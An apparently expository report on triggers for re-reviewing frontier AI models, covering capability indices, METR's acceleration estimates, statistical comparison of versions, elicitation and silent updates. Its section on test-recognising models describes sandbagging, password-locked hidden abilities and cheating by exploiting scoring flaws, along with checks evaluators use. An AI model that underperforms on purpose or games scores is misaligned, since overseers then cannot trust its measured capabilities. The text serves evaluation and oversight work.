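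The rule compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview. Anthropic gained 16 points in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The same gain took 357 days in the baseline period, so the ratio is 2.66. Even a comparison with Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of only 3.29. Mythos Preview scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to trip the rule.

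These ratios are less exact than two decimal places suggest. In December, Kaplan published a score of 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two points higher than the reading from the chart. If that were the only change, the baseline would rise to 18.4 points a year and the ratio for Mythos Preview would fall to 2.37. Anthropic may also have recalculated its other scores, so a company should take every score in the formula from the same version of the index.

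The rule uses release dates because companies rarely publish the date a model became available internally. A company could avoid triggering it by delaying a model's release for a few months, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits may be needed to detect this.

A rate trigger cannot replace a jump trigger. A company whose models improve exactly on trend will never trip a rate trigger, but after a year its newest model will be 16 points stronger than the last one it reviewed.

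### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Suppose a company's index score rises by 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. If the company compares each year with the one before, the ratio is always 2, and a 5x rule never triggers oversight. If it compares each year with the first, the ratios are 2, 4 and 8, and the rule triggers oversight in the fourth year. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a fixed baseline period, because a trend line that the company keeps updating would hide the acceleration it should detect.

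The choice of baseline period still greatly affects the ratio. Epoch AI compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the ECI and two other measures, capability jumped once when these models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. A baseline that ends before reasoning models appeared will therefore give a ratio two to three times higher than a baseline drawn entirely from reasoning models.

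OpenAI's policy uses 2024 as its baseline period, while Anthropic's used 2018 to 2024 until version 3.0. A longer period gives a more precise estimate of the rate of progress, but the estimate may also be lower if progress was already speeding up, and a lower baseline rate makes the trigger easier to reach.

### Doubled progress for a year, or five times for three months

The 5x figure comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Effective compute grows 9x in a baseline year, so it would grow 81x in a year at twice that rate of progress.

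Both rules correspond to a 12-month lead over the trend. Five times the normal rate for three months yields 15 months of progress in three, and twice the normal rate for a year yields 24 months of progress in 12. But a company that progressed at a steady 2.5x would cross Anthropic's 2x threshold and never cross the 5x one, however long it kept up that rate. Anterola and colleagues offer the 5x rule as a minimum that all three leading companies could accept, not as the best threshold.

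*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of Anthropic's threshold in force since July, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and it must be plausible that the automation of research is responsible, rather than more compute or other inputs. The concern is that a company whose models speed up the development of their successors could see progress accelerate further with each generation.

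The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the gain has happened, whereas the 5x rule measures only past gains. A new model could not have helped with the research that produced it, so its own contribution to research does not show up until its successor comes out.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's early evidence on this question was weak. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and objected to the survey's small sample and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for other reasons, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

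By August, according to Anthropic's public Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

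METR published the review on November 5 alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

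- The AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. This is relevant to the second half of Anthropic's threshold. The first half concerns whether progress had doubled, and the index alone cannot settle that because the confidence interval extends well to either side of 2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check how much that evidence adds.

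Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. This is a serious limitation for any rate trigger that outsiders might want to apply themselves.

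The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when their rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled as reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models had no such break then, but their rate doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests this may be the same improvement in training, reaching Anthropic a year later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 but attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI, so the two accounts partly overlap. Anthropic's threshold depends on which account is right, but the 5x rule applies either way, because Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause.

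In the days before METR's report, Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. The wording of the threshold permits this, so the company did not have to decide whether 1.9 was close enough to 2.

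### A sevenfold change in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two weeks later, OpenAI released figures that gave a much larger ratio. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki proposed that each company commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Those limits are absolute thresholds, but the same data can also be used for a rate trigger.

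*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is striking because loss normally falls more and more slowly when compute grows steadily. A 5x rule applied to these slopes would have triggered oversight.

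The steep line may reflect a catch-up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so the gains from two years of research arrived within a few months. On this view, the steep line is one large step, and the old rate may return. The distinction matters a great deal for a rate trigger meant to detect research that accelerates itself, but hardly matters for a jump trigger, since the new model is far ahead of the old one either way.

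*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several problems with the measurement itself: the sample of test text was small, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and scores are hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. The measure therefore shows hardly any progress over a period when OpenAI's models improved enormously.

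The ECI does not show a matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Until somebody explains the gap, a company could get a ratio above 5 or one far below it, depending on which scale it chose.

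Kaplan also worries that a company could change its loss figure by adjusting its training data or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

### When an overall index hides a dangerous jump

The main objection to any single number is that a model can improve greatly at one dangerous skill while its overall score barely changes. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 benchmarks, one of which tests hacking. If a new model gains 40 points on that benchmark and nothing on the others, the index rises by only 2 points, too little to set off a 10-point trigger. The ECI is even worse at detecting some dangers. *Frontier Lag* lists its five groups of benchmarks as coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and *agentic* tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools. None of these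 groups is specifically about virology or breaking into networks.

Skills improve at different speeds. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Even within hacking, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on long attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, but only slightly better on evading detection.

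One remedy is a separate scale for each kind of danger, which the same statistics can produce. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the ECI's method to a single field, computer science research. Its points are easier to interpret than ECI points because ten of them equal one *logit*, the amount of ability that raises a 50% chance of success to 73% when the slope is 1. A single field has fewer tasks to draw on, so *FrontierCS 2* also uses the margin by which each attempt beat or missed a human solution, so that a near miss counts for more than a complete failure.

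A company may not need new tests. *Messier* (2026) pools existing results from many AI agents, sorts the tasks by field, and fits a simpler statistical model that has a difficulty for each task but no slope. The resulting rankings closely match Epoch AI's. This match supports the method and suggests that an AI model's general ability accounts for much of its performance in each field. But it isn't evidence against sudden jumps in one field, because a ranking stays the same whether the best model leads by 1 point or by 40.

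Each separate scale is based on fewer tasks than the overall index, so its score is less certain, and a company that watches ten scales has ten chances of a false alarm. Separate scales also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list, which is a reason to keep the overall index as well. Kaplan likewise favours several measures over one, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Under a rule that uses both the index and separate scales, a model that gained 3 points overall and 14 on the hacking scale would get a full review of its hacking ability, and the company could rely on its earlier review for the rest.

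## Telling a real jump from a measurement error

On any scale, a measured gain can combine a real change in ability with the effects of luck, differences in the test set-up and sometimes the model's reaction to the test itself. A trigger based on the measured gain can therefore go wrong in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the company reviews a model that has not improved enough to need it. In a *missed jump*, the company releases a much more capable model while relying on an old review.

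### Who pays for each error

Most false alarms burden the company itself, by taking up staff time and delaying a release. A missed jump can harm people who had no say in the decision, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and the company may bear only a small part of that harm.

Suppose a full review costs $1 million, including the delay, and would prevent $50 million of harm if the jump is real. The review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a real jump is above 2%. If the company would bear only $5 million of that harm, the review is worth the cost to the company only when the chance is above 20%. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore set the trigger too high, even if it measures everything correctly.

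This also affects how much evidence a trigger should require. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce an effect, because a false discovery misleads other researchers. If a company requires equally strong evidence before it starts a review, it avoids unnecessary work but leaves the public with the risk of a missed jump.

### Counting the tasks that changed

Suppose the invented company gives the reference model and a new model the same 40 hacking tasks. The reference model solves 16 and the new model solves 22, a gain of 15 percentage points. The new model solved 8 tasks that the reference model failed, and failed 2 that the reference model solved. The two models had the same result on the other 30 tasks.

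McNemar's exact test uses only the 10 tasks on which the results differ. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 8 heads in 10 tosses is 5.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, giving a two-sided *p-value* of about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance.

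Now suppose the company uses 100 tasks, and the new model gains 20 and loses 5. The gain is still 15 points, but the p-value is about 0.004, which means chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

Both calculations are *paired comparisons*, because they compare the two models task by task. If the company looked only at the totals of 16 and 22, the margin of error on the 15-point gain would be about 22 points instead of 15. Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. To be distinguishable, two models need to differ by about 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. If the tester also averages many answers to each problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

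The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable on small tests. For the 40-task result, it gives a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to 30 points, which suggests a significant gain, although the exact test found none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulations to show that the usual intervals are too narrow on small test sets, including in paired comparisons. The formula gives a margin of error of zero when a model succeeds on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 of its runs, but the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, puts its true success rate between 76% and 100%.

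Cyber ranges are especially prone to this problem because testers make few attempts. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in none, which gives a p-value of 0.21. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, and the p-value for its improvement over the earlier checkpoint is 0.37. Completions alone are not convincing evidence of either jump, so the case for both rests on the number of steps completed and on results from other tests.

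### Running each task more than once

A model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI web development, compared two runs of the same model on 980 tasks. Even with the model's *temperature* (the setting that controls randomness in its output) at zero, 113 tasks, or 11.5%, switched between pass and fail. At that rate, four or five of the invented company's 40 tasks would switch between two runs of the same model, about half as many as the 10 that switched when the model changed.

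*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, running each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be pure luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

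Extra runs remove only one kind of luck. The choice of tasks is another, since a different set of 40 might have suited the new model less well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. In simplified form, the smallest gain that a paired test can reliably detect is:

2.8 × √[(*T* + *R* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*]

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. *T* measures how much the true gain varies from task to task, and *R* measures how much the two models' results vary from run to run. The 2.8 comes from the same 5% and 80% standards as the formula for uplift studies. Adding tasks reduces the effect of both *T* and *R*, while adding attempts reduces only the effect of *R*.

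In one of Miller's examples, *T* is 1/9, *R* is 1/3 and the test has 198 questions. Making ten attempts at each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the same values of *T* and *R*, a suite like AISI's, which has 95 tasks and five attempts at each, could reliably detect a gain of about 12 points. Even unlimited attempts would only lower that to just under 10 points, so a company with a 10-point trigger and a suite this size would do better to add tasks than attempts.

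The tester has to average the attempts at each task before calculating the margin of error, because five attempts at 40 tasks are not 200 independent results. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the comparison less precise.

### Related tasks and many dangers

Tasks are often variations on one another. Suppose five of the eight tasks that the new model gained involve the same flaw on slightly different websites. A model that learns to exploit the flaw will probably solve all five, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than five. If the company counts them as one, the new model has gained 4 tasks and lost 2, and the p-value rises from 0.11 to 0.69.

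Testers group related tasks and calculate a margin of error that allows for the grouping. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin was three times the one that ignored the grouping. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To get a confidence interval, a computer runs a *hierarchical bootstrap*, in which it repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the result each time.

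METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so readers can't work out the uncertainty of a jump from its published intervals. In each bootstrap sample, a company should use the same tasks for both models and calculate the gain. Comparing separate intervals instead can give a very different estimate of the uncertainty. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that its uncertainty about different models was highly correlated, because much of it came from the choice of tasks. When METR removed seven flawed tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 both rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

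Testing for many dangers at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company checks ten unrelated skills and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, an unchanged model has a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six real models in pairs. Five of the 15 differences looked significant, but only three remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons.

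The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten skills, each p-value would have to be below 0.005, which the 100-task result of 0.004 just meets. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9 and so on, and stops at the first that misses its threshold. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to every comparison, so a tester can't correct only for the ones they report.

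These corrections reduce false alarms but cause more missed jumps. They would also make a company's trigger less sensitive to old dangers when it adds tests for new ones. A better response to a suspicious result is to repeat the test for that danger on fresh tasks, since a real jump will probably appear again, unlike a lucky result.

### The average or the upper end

A company can apply its 10-point trigger to the measured gain or to the upper end of the gain's confidence interval. Under the second rule, it starts a review unless the test results suggest a gain of 10 points or more is unlikely. A third option is to start a review only if the gain is statistically significant.

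The table gives approximate error rates for the three rules, assuming the two models' results differ on a quarter of the tasks. A false alarm is a review of a model that is no better than the old one, and a missed jump is a failure to review a model that is really 15 points better.

| Start a review if | False alarms, 40 tasks | Missed jumps, 40 tasks | False alarms, 400 tasks | Missed jumps, 400 tasks |
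|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured gain is at least 10 points | 13% | 20% | Under 1% | 2% |
| The gain is statistically significant | 1% | 64% | 2% | Under 1% |
| The upper end of the 95% interval is at least 10 points | 75% | 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

With 40 tasks, the significance rule misses most real jumps, so a company can reduce its reviews by using a small test. The upper-end rule sends three quarters of unchanged models to review on a test that small, so a company that wants fewer reviews has to test more thoroughly. With 400 tasks, both rules work well here, although the significance rule would also flag gains of 5 points, which the company had decided not to worry about.

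METR used the upper end of an uncertainty range when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though it compared that figure with an absolute level of capability rather than measuring a jump. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months and took the 97.5th percentile, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying, so it judged the risk to be low.

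The upper end of an estimate's interval can also be misleading when a test has too few hard tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval that extended to 20 hours 25 minutes. A rule that started a review when the upper end reached 20 hours would have been triggered. But METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out a high value, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. METR later increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

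Choices in the analysis can also change the result. Excluding the public tasks in METR's suite lowers Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. METR also found that if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have *fallen* from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fitted to the data would have had a different shape. A company that chooses its method after seeing the scores can therefore often decide whether its analysis shows a jump.

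### The same tools or the best tools

Statistics cannot correct for a difference in elicitation. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness, but its preliminary estimate with OpenAI's Codex harness was less than an hour. The previous model, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the choice of harness made far more difference than the new model did. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, differences due to elicitation were much larger than differences between model versions.

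*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files, using three harnesses. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and GPT-5.5's by only about 6. One harness also came with different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The strongest Claude model gained the most from the more structured harnesses, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. The study also cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

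The best harness can differ between two versions of a model. Suppose the reference model scores 40 with harness X and 50 with harness Y, while the new model scores 54 with X and 52 with Y. The gain is 14 points with X but only 2 with Y. An attacker would pick the better harness for each model, so the gain that matters for misuse is from 50 to 54, or 4 points. A company should therefore test both models with the same harness, and also spend equal effort searching for the best harness for each. It should do this search on separate practice tasks, because if it tries many harnesses on the real test and picks the highest score, part of that score will be luck.

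Token budgets can also affect the size of a measured jump. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, where the published limit was 64,000, and scores rose substantially. Larger budgets also raised scores in mathematics and command-line tasks. As in AISI's hacking tests, a low limit can reduce newer models' scores more than older models', so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

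Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting does not. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, describes experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. In another experiment, prompting was enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but for one of the models, only fine-tuning worked on a programming task.

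Because methods keep improving, a company also needs to retest the reference model. Suppose model A scored 40 when the company reviewed it, and version C later scored 52 with a harness that did not exist at the time. If A scores 49 with the same harness, then 9 of the 12 points came from the better harness and only 3 from C itself. The company should still review C, because the retest doesn't update A's review, which describes a model that scored 40, and customers can now get 52 from C.

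OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave room for better techniques or treat results as valid only for a limited time.

Old scores can also become outdated when the test changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates older models on a larger set of tasks, and attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. About a month later, METR corrected an error in its statistical model. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. A company that had corrected only the newer model's score would have measured the jump incorrectly.

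### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, and may even underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR wrote that previous models had shown significant awareness of tests, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise METR's tasks fairly easily. METR found no evidence of sandbagging by the model, but considered its evidence on this weak.

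Even a little sandbagging could hide a jump. Suppose the reference model can solve 40% of the tasks and the new one 55%. If the new model deliberately fails a tenth of the tasks it could solve, it scores 49.5%, and the measured gain drops from 15 points to 9.5, just under the trigger. If both models do this equally often, they score 36% and 49.5%, and the gain is still 13.5 points. The comparison is therefore most misleading when one model sandbags much more than the other.

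Evaluators use several checks, none of them conclusive:

- **Reading the model's reasoning.** METR looked through 81 records of test attempts in which the reasoning was visible. An automated monitor covered most of them and flagged seven for possible sandbagging, all of which proved to be false alarms when people read them. In an earlier trial, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. The method also fails if a model's written reasoning leaves out its real reasons, so METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
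- **Fine-tuning on good examples.** This can restore withheld abilities, but it can also teach new ones. A company should give the reference model the same training, so that it doesn't mistake a lesson for a hidden skill.
- **Adding noise to the model's weights**, the numbers it learned in training. A model that is already doing its best gets predictably worse as the noise increases. *What Lies Beyond Perception* reports that models trained to underperform showed unexpected improvements instead. Only someone with access to the weights can run this check.
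- **Comparing the score with other evidence**, such as results on other benchmarks, the developer's expectations from the amount of training, and the experience of people who use the model.

Models can also score too high by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and staff confirmed that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as successes would have raised the model's time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. A company that checks only the new model's runs for cheating will make the jump look smaller than it is.

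### A protocol for comparing two versions

An evaluator could compare a new model with a reviewed one as follows. The numbers fit the invented company's 10-point trigger.

1. **Write the plan before seeing any scores.** Name the reference model, the tasks for each danger, the size of gain that starts a review and the method of analysis. Decide how to treat broken tasks and cheating.
2. **Check that the test can detect the gain.** Use earlier results to estimate *T* and *R* in Miller's formula. If the smallest detectable gain is above 10 points, add tasks first and then attempts. If the reference model already solves more than 90% of the tasks, find a harder test.
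3. **Prepare both models equally.** Use low-refusal copies of each. Set up one shared harness, then give staff the same number of days to find the best harness for each model on practice tasks.
4. **Run both models afresh.** Use the same tasks during the same period, with at least five attempts per task and several token budgets. Do not reuse the reference model's old scores.
5. **Inspect the attempts.** Have staff read a random sample from both models without knowing which model produced which. Remove broken tasks for both, and count confirmed cheating as failure for both.
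6. **Check for underperformance.** Fine-tune both models on the same good examples and test them again. If the new model improves much more than the reference model, use the fine-tuned scores. Where possible, add noise to the weights as a second check.
7. **Calculate the gain for each danger separately.** Average the attempts at each task, subtract the reference model's average from the new model's, and find a 95% interval with a bootstrap that draws whole families of related tasks. With only a few dozen tasks, use an exact or Bayesian method instead.
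8. **Apply the trigger to the interval.** If the whole interval is below 10 points, go on to the next step. If the whole interval is above 10 points, start the review. If the interval includes 10 points, run one more batch of fresh tasks, of a size fixed in the plan, and start the review unless the combined interval is entirely below 10. Don't keep adding batches until the answer is convenient.
9. **Compare today's scores with the last review.** Test both models, each with its best harness, on the tasks used in that review. If either now scores at least 10 points more than the reference model did then, start a review, even if better tools account for the whole gain.
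10. **Keep everything needed to repeat the test.** Store both models, the tasks, the harnesses and the records of every attempt, so that the next evaluator can run the reference model again with newer methods.

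## Deciding what counts as a new version and noticing unannounced changes

The invented company runs this comparison on every planned release, so its trigger depends on what it counts as a release. Suppose it reviews version C, which scored 52, and a month later gives C a web browser, better agent software and three times as many tokens per task. C would now score 63. That 11-point gain would be enough to start a review, but nobody runs the test because the company hasn't released a new model.

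### What can raise a score under the same name

An AI product consists of a model and the software and settings around it. The company can change any of these, and most changes do not get a new version name.

| Change | Example | New version name? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The company trains a new model from scratch | Usually |
| Further training | More post-training on programming tasks | Usually, unless customers use a general name |
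| Tools | The model gets a browser or a command line | Rarely |
| Agent software | A better harness plans and checks the model's work | Not for the model |
| Retrieval | The model can search a new collection of documents | Rarely |
| System prompt | The company rewrites the model's standing instructions | Rarely |
| Routing | The product sends hard questions to a stronger model | Rarely |
| Computing budget per answer | The model may use more tokens before it answers | Rarely |

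The general names in the second row are *aliases*, which a company can point at a newer model at any time. A *pinned snapshot* is an identifier for one fixed model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights behind a model ID and to give any updated version a new ID. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same.

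Changing only the agent software can produce a large gain. *SIA* (2026), which describes a self-improving AI system, reports that the model gpt-oss-120b rose from 13.5% to 50.0% on a legal benchmark when only the agent software changed. Changing the weights as well raised the score to 70.1%. On a task to make a program run faster, however, better agent software hardly helped until the weights changed too.

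*HarnessX* (2026) reports that an automated method for improving harnesses raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Weaker models tended to gain more, unlike among the Claude models that Starace tested on harder tasks. But *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised harness could raise the average score while leaving the agent less able to solve harder problems. A company that tests a new harness should therefore look at scores on hard tasks separately.

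The computing budget can matter as much. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on 12 problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, scores rose by 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. A gain of that size would trigger the 10-point rule with no change to the model. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 points. On capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

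*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) likewise found that spending more per task raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive security work. This is weak evidence that bigger budgets favour attackers, since it rests on only one benchmark for each side, but it is a good reason to retest hacking skill when the budget goes up.

The amount of reasoning a model does can also change without notice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a model under the same fixed ID in June and August. In June, the model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs. In August, at the highest effort setting, it did so in every run but produced about 80% as much reasoning. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and recommends recording the date of every test as well as the model ID.

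### What version names tell outsiders

Outsiders often don't know what a company has changed in a model. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

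In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a *silent update* if it materially affects what users experience and the company does not publicly disclose it. They scored nine model providers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the provider publishes changes in behaviour. They also assessed seven *hosts*, companies that run other developers' models for customers, on four separate questions.

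The providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. All nine used version identifiers and seven published quantitative safety results, but it was hard to match the results to specific versions. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can choose a snapshot dated August 7, 2025. OpenAI did not specify which dated snapshot produced the results.

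Only Anthropic named a pinned snapshot that it had evaluated. This only partly identified what was tested, because some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model from the safety evaluation.

DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An evaluator who tested "deepseek-chat" at the start and end of that period would have compared two different models under one name. If the older model was no longer available, the evaluator also could not have retested it with newer tools. A careful customer could have tracked the releases through DeepSeek's public notes, but not from the name alone.

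One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The finding that no provider offers a full link is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. Their scores measure public disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still test its updates carefully in private.

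A stronger link is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a code calculated from its files, and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later.

### Three triggers and three duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "substantial modification" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

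- A *capability trigger*, as described earlier, requires a full re-evaluation after a large enough benchmark shift or a new dangerous capability. It also applies if the model's refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts.
- A *drift trigger* requires the provider to update its documentation. It applies if the model's answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount.
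- A *component trigger* requires the provider to disclose the change in a log within a fixed period. It applies to changes in system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budgets or the way the system splits text into tokens.

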